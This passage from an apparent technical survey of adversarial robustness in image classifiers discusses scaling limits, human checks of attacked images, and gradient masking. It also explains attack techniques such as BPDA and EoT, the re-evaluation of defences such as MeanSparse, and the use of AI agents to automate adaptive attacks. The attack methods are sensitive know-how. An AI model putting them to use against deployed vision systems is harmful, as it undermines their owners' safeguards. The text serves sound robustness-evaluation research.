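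It helps to put in the numbers for the 73.71% network. With N = 366 million, D = 500 million and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives about 74% for this network. That is close to the measured value, even though both the network and its dataset were larger than any behind the fit. (The line was fitted to a PGD attack, which usually gives about a point more than AutoAttack.)

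The floor makes up about four fifths of the predicted loss. The rest shrinks slowly because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes a network 18 times larger, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. If both terms vanished but the generator stayed the same, accuracy would be limited to about 84%. Raising that limit to 90% would require perfect generated images, with an FID of 0, which would lower the floor to 0.48.

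Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to this limit, which is also roughly their estimate of human performance, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024 about 3,000 years. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so they are extrapolating to hundreds of millions of times more computation than they used to train any network.

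The exact figures are uncertain when extrapolated that far. A second formula from the same researchers fits the data about as well but has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which would put the limit at 87%. Both formulas describe WideResNets trained with one method, and another architecture could have different constants. Wu's transformers may be an example, although a gain of 1.3 points is too small to tell. The safer conclusion is that scaling up the existing recipe won't bring accuracy near 100%, and that most of the remaining improvement would have to come from better generators, architectures or training algorithms.

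### When the attack changes the right answer

Some of the error that remains after adversarial training may come from the benchmark's labels rather than the networks. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, the benchmark keeps the label "horse" and counts the answer "dog" as wrong.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how often this happens. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three people and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The people then classified the originals. All three people were members of the research team, so they knew the dataset and the purpose of the study.

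On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, while GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of these four raters got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. Some had become too unclear to recognise, but for 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, as if the attack had changed the image to show a different object.

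The 90.46% estimate of human accuracy counts as correct both the images that people classified correctly and the 7,371 that the network had already classified correctly. It generously assumes that people would have made no mistakes on those 7,371. However, the raters also misclassified more than a tenth of the other 2,629 images in their original form, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and some are hard to identify even unaltered.

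Comparing people with networks here also calls for caution because AutoAttack chose these perturbations to fool one particular network, and nobody ran an equivalent attack on the human raters. The 90.46% therefore estimates how many attacked images still show their original class, not how robust people are. Bartoldson and colleagues regard its closeness to the scaling law's 90% as evidence for both figures. It is some evidence, but an estimate from three raters and a long extrapolation could easily agree to within a point by luck.

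The finding still affects how to read a fixed-norm benchmark, because near the top of the scale a higher score could require a network to give the original label to images that no longer fit it. Without the 727 invalid images, the best network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%, a gap of 17 points. Of the network's 2,629 errors, 1,902 are on images that people could still recognise. Invalid images are a reason to doubt the last ten points of the benchmark, but they explain only about a quarter of the best network's errors.

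The problem also gets worse as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made to attack a robust network fooled people more easily than images made to attack an ordinary one. An attack on a robust network often has to alter the visible object, while a weak network fails on patterns that nobody notices. Deleting one set of invalid images from the benchmark wouldn't solve the problem, because an attack on the next network would produce different ones. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that the threat model should require the attacked image to keep its class, but nobody can yet write that requirement as simply as a limit on pixel changes.

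### Other norms and larger budgets

Attackers don't have to stay within the perturbation budget used in training. An ℓ2 budget permits much larger changes to single pixels than training only on ℓ∞ attacks covers, and an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, lets an attacker concentrate the changes even more on a few pixels.

Training against one norm still gives some robustness to others. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their billion-weight network only on ℓ∞ attacks, and it scored 71.0% under ℓ∞, 70.4% under ℓ2 and 46.7% under ℓ1. These percentages depend on the budget chosen for each norm, so the similar ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores don't show that the network is equally robust to both. A more useful comparison is with older ℓ∞-trained networks. Wang and colleagues report an improvement over the best of these of about 14 points under ℓ2 and 13 under ℓ1.

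Architecture also affects how well robustness transfers to attacks not seen in training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first stage of several networks, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers that process it more gradually. Together with changes to the training scheme, this improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and improved it even more for the unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

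Under the same norm, robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. Training at the larger budget doesn't restore it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got only 30.7% from ten-step PGD training at 16/255. At a budget of half the pixel range, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could get more than 10% on CIFAR-10. Well before that point, invalid images would make the score hard to interpret.

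### Visible changes

A real attacker may not care whether a change is noticeable, as long as the classifier fails. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested such changes using coloured geometric patterns laid over the image, pasted objects, artistic styles and ordinary corruptions such as blur. The attacks did not limit the size of the change or use any knowledge of the network. Six people shown a selection of images overlaid with the geometric patterns classified more than 93% correctly, even at the highest opacity.

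The researchers then trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with patterns overlaid on half of the images. This is adversarial training in a broad sense, although the patterns were fixed in advance rather than computed from the network's gradients. The networks became more robust to the patterns they had seen and to new shapes, but not to new colours, so a network can learn the kind of attack it trains on quite narrowly. None of the three had ℓ∞ training, so the experiment can't show how well that would protect against visible patterns.

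Scaling up data and network size without adversarial training helped somewhat. Across 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, the attack success rate was about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as much data and about 13 points lower with a network ten times as large. The best network still misclassified about 10% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. These attacks were far weaker than a white-box search for the worst pattern.

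### Do robust networks categorise images as people do?

The input gradients of adversarially trained networks follow visible edges, which might suggest that the networks' decision boundaries lie roughly where people would put them. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images designed to make robust networks disagree.

They took the four ImageNet networks listed above, two at a time, and assigned each network in the pair a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". A search procedure then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until, for the same picture, one network gave a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". They made 1,008 such images and had 60 people choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

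Each network's answers matched people's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it, about the rate expected by chance. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85–87% of the time, so the images weren't simply unrecognisable. The networks' agreement with people stayed near 50% even for images on which all ten people gave the same answer.

The average across the four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks in each pair always gave opposite answers and every human choice therefore matched exactly one of them. Individual networks could still score higher or lower. In a simulation, a network with the same category preferences as the average person scored about 86% on its own targeted images, while its rivals scored lower. None of the real networks stood out in this way.

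The 17 other networks from RobustBench provide a fairer comparison because the researchers hadn't used them to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These images exist because some robust networks disagreed about them, so the gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between a network's robust accuracy and its agreement with people, though 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest one. Their explanation is that adversarial training keeps predictions stable in small boxes around natural photographs but does not directly constrain the network's decision boundaries between those boxes.

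## How can real robustness be told apart from a weak attack?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and for inference-time defences it can be far above the true value. Adversarial training produces an ordinary network, the kind that PGD and AutoAttack were designed to attack. An inference-time defence adds an operation between the image and the scores, which can make an attack fail without removing any adversarial examples. The reported gains over the underlying network are often only a few percentage points, so a slightly weak attack can account for all of them.

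A defender also has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence paper to a claimed proof, in that readers should assume the defence fails until the evaluation convinces them otherwise.

### Gradient masking

The strongest attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss, and gradient masking makes that gradient useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified three sources of masking in published defences.

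Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero, even though raising it to 0.71 would change the row. Rounding errors can also produce zero gradients by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers for marks on ballots were so confident that their output probabilities rounded to exactly 0 and 1, which made the attack's gradients zero.

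Randomness can also make gradients unreliable for an attack. Stochastic activation pruning sets some activations in each layer to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on their size, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next.

The third source is long iterative computation. Some defences run an optimization loop on each input, and the gradient has to pass back through every step. Over fifty steps, a gradient multiplied by 0.8 at each step shrinks to about 0.00001 of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.2 grows to about 9,000 times its original size.

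Masking can also occur without any of these. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found it in fully differentiable networks, and *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that some TRADES settings cause it. Adversarially trained networks therefore need checking too, although attacks have been much more reliable on them.

### Recovering a useful gradient

For a step with no useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, from the image to the loss, and a backward pass, from the loss to the image. BPDA keeps the real defence in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth function for the difficult step in the backward pass. If a cleaning step P returns an image close to the original, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The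 attack then works like this:

1. Compute P(x) and run the network on it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to P(x).
3. Move the original image x in that direction, project it back into the budget and repeat.

Suppose P rounds each pixel value down to the nearest tenth, and the attacker may change a value of 0.66 by up to 0.05. The network receives 0.6, and ordinary PGD leaves the pixel unchanged because the gradient is zero. If the loss rises with the rounded value, BPDA moves the pixel up to 0.71, and the network receives 0.7.

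Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The real defence has to stay in the forward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

For randomness, the usual answer is expectation over transformation, EoT, which averages the gradient over several random draws r₁, …, rₙ:

(1/n) × [∇ₓL(f_r₁(x), y) + … + ∇ₓL(f_rₙ(x), y)]

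Averaging n independent draws reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so 100 draws reduce it tenfold but require 100 times the computation. The original test of stochastic activation pruning used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at each of many steps, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at ε = 0.031.

BPDA can skip a long loop in the backward pass by treating it as the identity, but this is a poor approximation when the loop changes the image over many steps. In their 2022 study of inference-time defences, Croce and colleagues addressed this in one case by averaging the gradients at all the intermediate images. Another method, reparameterization, searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so the attacker never has to differentiate through it. With enough computation, an attacker can also use the exact gradient. *Towards Understanding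 the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) did this by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and found lower robustness than earlier papers had reported.

These attacks can be slow, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Attacks that need no gradient through the defence

An attacker can also make adversarial examples for the underlying network and try them on the defended one. This transfer attack takes little compute and often works, because the two networks share their weights.

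Among black-box attacks, Square Attack uses the defence's output scores, and RayS uses only the predicted label. Label-only attacks are useful against defences that mainly change the network's confidence. Croce and colleagues tested one such defence, an input-cleaning method with a published robust accuracy of 79.2%. RayS reduced the network's accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence.

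Transfer tests can overstate a defence's robustness, however. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails or when the network already misclassifies the image. Suppose the underlying network classifies 85 of 100 images correctly and AutoAttack breaks 31 of them. The "attacked" set then has 31 perturbed images and 69 clean ones. A defence that doesn't change the network's predictions on clean images will get 54 of the 69 right without facing any attack. The 31 perturbed images may not transfer well either, because once AutoAttack finds a wrong answer, it doesn't go on to increase the network's confidence in it. If eight of them fail to transfer, the defence scores 62%, compared with 54% for the underlying network.

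Croce and colleagues found this problem in the evaluation of a defence that passes activations through a neural ODE, a layer defined by a differential equation. The underlying network had a robust accuracy of 53.9%. When they transferred AutoAttack's output from that network, the defended network scored 60.9%, an apparent gain of seven points. Its score fell to 52.2% when they instead transferred the perturbations with the highest loss, including those that had failed to fool the underlying network.

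### How published defences have held up

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. These are some of the results at ε = 0.031:

| Defence | Dataset | Published robust accuracy | After adaptive attack |
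|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

The two defences that survived were Mądry's adversarial training, at 47% accuracy, and a variant of it. Adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse, probably because the attack used during training was too weak to prepare the network for BPDA. The original thermometer encoding paper had already hinted that its white-box attack was weak. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

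*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

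The attacks that broke these defences after publication needed no new techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others maximized a loss that didn't properly measure the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have missed adversarial examples. The replacement attacks were usually simpler. For instance, perturbing an image until its activations at an inner layer matched those of a natural image from another class was enough to defeat several defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

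One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. Small changes to the input alter which activations survive, so the output jumps and the gradient becomes uninformative. The defence's published robust accuracy was 52.4%, but in RobustBench, Croce and colleagues later measured 18.5% with AutoAttack and 7.4% after running Square Attack from 30 random starts.

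A 2022 study by Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that adapt to each input and compared each with its underlying network. Eight were tested on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 and one at 2/255. The published robust accuracy was too high for every defence, by 4.7 to 52.5 percentage points. Of the five defences built on networks that were already robust, four lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 to 5.5 points and one made no difference. The other four were built on networks with little or no robustness and reached 3.7% to 33.7%. Most of these tests used 1,000 images, so a loss of one or two points is weak evidence of harm, but none of the robust networks showed a benefit.

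The most effective attack differed from defence to defence, so Croce and colleagues recommend a sequence of tests. Researchers should transfer attacks from the underlying network, run black-box attacks, and then attack the full defence with its own gradients. They should use BPDA where those gradients are unusable, and EoT or a fixed random seed where the defence is random. Finally, they should write an attack for that particular defence. If it is no stronger than the non-adaptive attacks, as in two of the nine original papers, it probably needs more work.

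"Ensemble everything everywhere", a more recent example, combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers at several noisy image resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Re-evaluations can also be wrong, and an earlier version of this one had a bug that made the perturbations ten times too large.

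An adaptive evaluation can also provide evidence that a defence is robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct the image before classification. One did well against attacks using its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA. Another, which produced more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under the same tests. Attacks using this second defence's true gradients were usually the strongest or close to it, as expected when gradients are not masked.

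### Testing the attack itself

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a way to catch a weak attack without first having to build a better one. Their binarization test gives the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run them through the defended network and record the activations just before the final layer.
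3. Train a new final layer to give the original image and the inner points one label and the edge points another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this new two-class network.

Every edge point is an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should nearly always find one. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also ran a random search with about as many queries as the attack, because a test that random search can pass is too easy to be useful.

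The test flagged eleven of thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had been too weak. In one case, the attack found the planted adversarial examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalization statistics, the averages it uses to rescale activations, change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the rate to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

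The test missed two weak evaluations. One had attacked the label that the network predicted instead of the correct label, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this because its two-class network is always right before the attack. In the other case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be reliable. The basic version also assumes a linear final layer, but it doesn't change the earlier layers, so it should work for many defences that alter activations.

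AttackBench, described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), compares gradient-based attacks on a shared set of networks. Each attack gets the same number of forward and backward passes, and its score depends on how close it comes to the smallest adversarial perturbations that any of the attacks found. These scores help researchers choose a good standard attack, but even the best attack may be weak against a new defence that masks the gradient from all of them.

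AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded "cannot be automated" because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, and 24 simplified ones written for teaching. An agent receives the paper and the code and has to produce adversarial examples. In the July 2025 version, the best combination of agents tested broke 87% of the simplified defences but 37% of the real ones. A single agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real ones. Newer models would probably do better, which could make a serious adaptive attack a routine part of testing a defence.

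### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench avoids most of these difficulties by excluding defences that are hard to attack in a standard way. Its three admission rules, described earlier, match the three sources of masking, and Croce and colleagues give a reason for each. Without gradients, an attacker has to use weaker black-box methods or a hand-made BPDA substitute. A random network can classify the same image differently on each run, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Differentiating through an optimization loop is difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

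The objection is that the rules exclude most inference-time methods, whether or not they work. *VanillaBench* calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark, so a method that can't appear there is easy to overlook. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them once a reliable standard test exists. *Auto-ART* reports that no single procedure yet covers both deterministic and random defences. Given how many published robustness figures have dropped sharply on retesting, leaving these methods out is more sensible than ranking them on AutoAttack scores, but their absence from the leaderboard isn't evidence that they fail.

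The rules allow some inference-time defences. MeanSparse qualifies because it applies the same fixed operation to every image. The leaderboard also lists a version of the neural ODE defence, at 64.20%, although the 2022 study found that the method did not help a different underlying network. For borderline cases, AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

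### Warning signs

The quality of evaluations still varies. *ATAC* (2025), which presents a defence for the image-and-text model CLIP, includes two attacks built with full knowledge of the defence's components. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which presents another defence for CLIP, reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD of 74.3% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 83.7% at 8/255 and 84.5% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so the attacks with larger budgets must have missed adversarial examples that the 1/255 attack found.

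Most of the following signs come from Athalye and colleagues and from the 2022 study by Croce and colleagues. Any of them is a reason to distrust a reported robust accuracy:

- Robust accuracy stays level or rises as the budget grows.
- Some images survive an attack with an unlimited budget.
- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats PGD.
- A black-box or transfer attack beats the white-box attack.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
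- AutoAttack looks weaker than plain PGD in a transfer test.
- The defence uses randomness or an optimization loop, but the paper reports only standard attacks.
- The paper gives no result for the underlying network under an equally strong attack.

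## Can fixed changes to a network's activations make it more robust?

Current evidence suggests that fixed changes to a network's activations make it only slightly more robust. Researchers have set activations to zero at random, kept only the largest ones, flattened small variations and removed directions from a network's representation. On adversarially trained networks, the better methods add one to five percentage points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but most of these gains have shrunk or disappeared under closer testing.

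Each method applies an operation T to the activations partway through a network. The simplest versions of T treat every image alike, while others adjust to the image by a rule chosen in advance. A perturbation of the pixels can affect the scores only by changing the activations in between. If T discards variation that matters little for classifying ordinary images, it may also discard the changes caused by the perturbation. But a white-box attacker knows T and can search for a perturbation whose effect T doesn't remove.

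### Random pruning and k-winners-take-all

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) treats defence as a game. An attacker who knows exactly what a network will compute can prepare for it, so the method chooses at random which activations to keep. In each layer, it makes random draws, typically as many as the layer has activations, and an activation's chance of being picked in each draw is proportional to its size. The method sets activations that are never picked to zero and divides each of the others by its probability of being picked at least once.

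Suppose a layer has the activations 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the method makes four draws. The 5 has a 94% chance of surviving (1 − 0.5⁴) and becomes 5.3 if it does. Each 1 has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) and becomes 2.9 if it survives. Every activation keeps its original value on average, so the network still works fairly well without retraining, especially if its outputs are averaged over many runs.

Dhillon and colleagues applied this pruning method to a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. Under a multi-step attack at 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 31.0% to 76.7%. However, the attack took only four steps, and adversarial examples made for the unpruned network cut the pruned network's accuracy further, to 50.8%. The researchers attributed this to attacks on a random network being noisy and computationally demanding, but a transfer attack that beats a direct one is also a warning sign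 of gradient masking. They also tried six other ways of adding noise or removing weights, but none matched the pruning method, and they did not establish why only pruning seemed to work.

Stochastic activation pruning turned out not to work, although the first demonstration of this was flawed. Athalye and colleagues reported 0% robust accuracy, but they had tested an incorrect reimplementation of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the reimplementation didn't average the outputs over several runs. Athalye's group had doubled the number of draws to restore normal clean accuracy, which left much less pruning to attack.

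Against the correct version, the attack produced its target class on fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps. Examples transferred from the unpruned network succeeded on 70%. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, with pruning in the forward pass but not the backward pass, and robust accuracy fell to 0.1% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). That budget is twice the one in the original test, so the 76.7% and the 0.1% aren't directly comparable, but an undefended network does about as badly at 8/255.

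*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed a deterministic activation function that keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, where k is a fixed fraction of the layer's size. Suppose a layer produces 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.10, and k is 2. The output is 0.90, 0.70, 0 and 0. Raising the third value by 0.02 switches the second activation off and the third on, giving 0.90, 0, 0.71 and 0. The gradient for the third value is zero until the switch happens, so it can't be used to predict this effect.

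Square Attack later cut this defence's robust accuracy from a published 52.4% to 7.4%. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the original evaluation used standard gradient attacks and a weak transfer attack, and the defence's developers expected it to help against black-box attacks too. Tramèr and colleagues cite this defence as an example of how combining such a method with adversarial training can backfire, as it did for thermometer encoding.

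### How MeanSparse works

Later methods mostly start from a network that is already robust. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training weakens non-robust features without eliminating them, and that the remnants appear as small variations around each activation's mean. Values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about a particular image, but an attacker can still exploit the variation among them.

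In a convolutional network, a channel holds the responses of one filter at every position in the image. MeanSparse works on each channel separately:

1. Run the training images through the network once and record the channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Choose a constant α, the same for the whole network.
3. At inference, replace any value within ασ of μ by μ, and leave all other values as they are.

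Step 3 happens just before each activation function. In a channel with μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, setting α to 0.25 makes the operation replace every value within 0.125 of the mean, from 0.275 to 0.525, with the mean. If an attack moves a value from 0.45 to 0.51, both become 0.4, so the attack no longer affects that value. But if an attack moves a value from 0.52 to 0.53, the operation enlarges the change from 0.01 to 0.13, because 0.52 becomes 0.4 and 0.53 stays the same.

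The method therefore removes small changes in the middle of the range and magnifies those that cross the edge of that range. Whether this helps depends on how often an attacker can reach the edge and whether the attack can find it. If a channel's values are normally distributed, about 20% of them lie within 0.25σ of the mean.

Amini and colleagues derived the operation from a training penalty on the number of activations that differ from their mean. They don't use it in training, because its gradient is zero around the mean, where many values lie. Instead they add it to a finished network and try several values of α, looking for the highest robust accuracy that leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. Under AutoAttack, it improved some of the strongest networks on RobustBench:

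| Dataset and network | Budget | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 0.5, ℓ2 | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 4/255, ℓ∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% |

The gain depends on how much variation the method removes. On another CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss rose from 73.87% to 74.74% at α = 0.25, then fell to 72.37% at α = 0.5, probably because the method was discarding information that the network needed.

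MeanSparse improves robustness more when it is applied at many layers. In a ResNet-18 with 17 activation functions, applying it at any single one improved robustness by at most about 0.2 points at α = 0.2, while applying it at all of them improved robustness by 1.25. Centring on zero instead of the channel's mean gave a slightly larger gain in robustness but lowered clean accuracy more.

### Does MeanSparse stop attacks or hide their targets?

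The operation's flat range makes it harder to test. Small changes to an activation within that range don't change the output, so the gradient through it is zero and an attacker can't use it to find which direction leads out of the range. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients and that this could explain its gains under white-box attacks. They tried two other kinds of attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

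Square Attack, which needs no gradients, left 57.4% of test images correctly classified without MeanSparse and 60.3% with α = 0.2. This is some evidence of a real gain, but it doesn't settle the matter. Auto-PGD lowers accuracy without MeanSparse to 49.1%, so Square Attack misses many adversarial examples even on the unmodified network. It therefore can't show whether MeanSparse protects the images that only gradient attacks can get misclassified. Flat regions can also mislead Square Attack, because it searches randomly and keeps a change only if it helps the attack.

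Their other test was an adaptive attack, a version of PGD that maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ × (change in the activations that MeanSparse flattens)

The second term discourages the attack from spending its budget on changes that the operation would erase, and steers it towards activations that pass through unaltered. Comparing the results with ordinary attacks on the same network shows how little this tested:

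| Attack on ResNet-18, 8/255 | No MeanSparse | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% | 55.50% |
| Adaptive attack (better of two versions) | 51.56% | 53.56% | 55.26% |
| Auto-PGD, not adapted | 49.12% | 50.37% | 51.36% |

The adaptive attack was slightly stronger than plain PGD but three to four points weaker than Auto-PGD, which isn't tailored to MeanSparse. It also relied on the true gradient, which is zero wherever MeanSparse replaces an activation with its mean. An obvious test is missing: BPDA with the identity as the substitute, whose output never differs from the real one by more than ασ. Essentially the same change to the attack broke stochastic activation pruning.

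The ImageNet results give another reason for caution, because AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that a simpler attack, PGD with 50 steps, found. AutoAttack normally leaves fewer images correctly classified than PGD does. On the original Swin-L, accuracy was 59.56% under AutoAttack and 61.42% under PGD. After Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse, it was 62.12% under AutoAttack and 61.78% under PGD. The gain was therefore 2.6 points under AutoAttack but only 0.4 under PGD.

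Apparently no separate published study has re-tested MeanSparse, but RobustBench provides an independent figure for the CIFAR-10 record. As noted earlier, a stronger attack lowers the network's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse, so there is no sign of a benefit on that network. *VanillaBench* still ranks the MeanSparse version first for robustness on CIFAR-10 because it uses only AutoAttack results. The gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet came from the same operation and the same kind of test, so they deserve similar suspicion.

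### Projecting onto robust features

A fixed change doesn't have to mask gradients. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, remove whole directions from the last set of activations before the scores. A direction here is a particular combination of activations that rise and fall together. The method finds these directions in the training data (they are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix) and gives each one a score for every class:

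score = λ × (β · u)²

Here u is the direction, λ measures how large the activations typically are along it, and β is the final layer's weights for that class. The method selects the K highest-scoring directions for each class and discards any direction not selected for at least one class.

For example, a class might rely on two directions. Activations are large along the first (λ = 4), and its weight is 0.5, so its score is 4 × 0.5² = 1. Activations are small along the second (λ = 0.1), and its weight is 2, so its score is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. If an attacker can move the activations by 0.3 along each direction, the class score can shift by 0.15 through the first and by 0.6 through the second. Dropping the second direction removes 80% of the attacker's influence but only 29% of what the two directions contribute to recognising the class on average. Adversarial training applies the same idea to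 a linear classifier by shifting weight from many weak features to one strong feature.

Singh and colleagues support the rule with a proof for a simplified model that predicts numbers instead of classes. They derive a lower bound on the robustness of a set of features and show which projection maximises the bound. The practical method approximates that projection with less computation.

Projecting the activations gives the same scores as projecting the final layer's weights β once in advance. The defended network is therefore an ordinary network with a different final layer. It has no operations with zero gradient and no randomness, so standard attacks should work on it as well as they do on any adversarially trained network.

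The gains are small. Singh and colleagues report that robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.53% to 61.02% on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, and from 31.08% to 31.91% on CIFAR-100 for another network of the same design. Both results use the best value of K they found. When K equaled the number of classes, the CIFAR-100 gain was 0.2 points, or about 21 of the 10,000 test images.

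Even the CIFAR-10 gain is probably overstated. The projected network classified 60.38% of images correctly under FAB alone, which is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Its accuracy under all four attacks can't be higher than that, so the 61.02% is too high, and the improvement is at most about 0.9 points.

Singh and colleagues' tests on smaller ResNet-18 networks show gains of one to two points under PGD, but the comparison is flawed. The underlying network had 42.2% robust accuracy on PGD examples made for it, but only 34.8% on examples made for the projected version. For another network, the figures were 40.0% and 3.9%. They take this as evidence that the projected network is stronger. As with random pruning, it more likely means that the direct attack on the underlying network was weak or that the experiment contained an error.

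### Keeping the neurons that matter for one class

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) first measured how attacks affect individual neurons (channels in a late layer). They identified the neurons most important to each class and ran PGD on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. When an attack succeeded, activity fell by an average of 33% in neurons important to the correct class and rose by 33% in those important to the wrong class. Other neurons hardly changed. When an attack failed, activity fell by an average of 48% in the correct class's neurons but didn't rise in those of the other classes.

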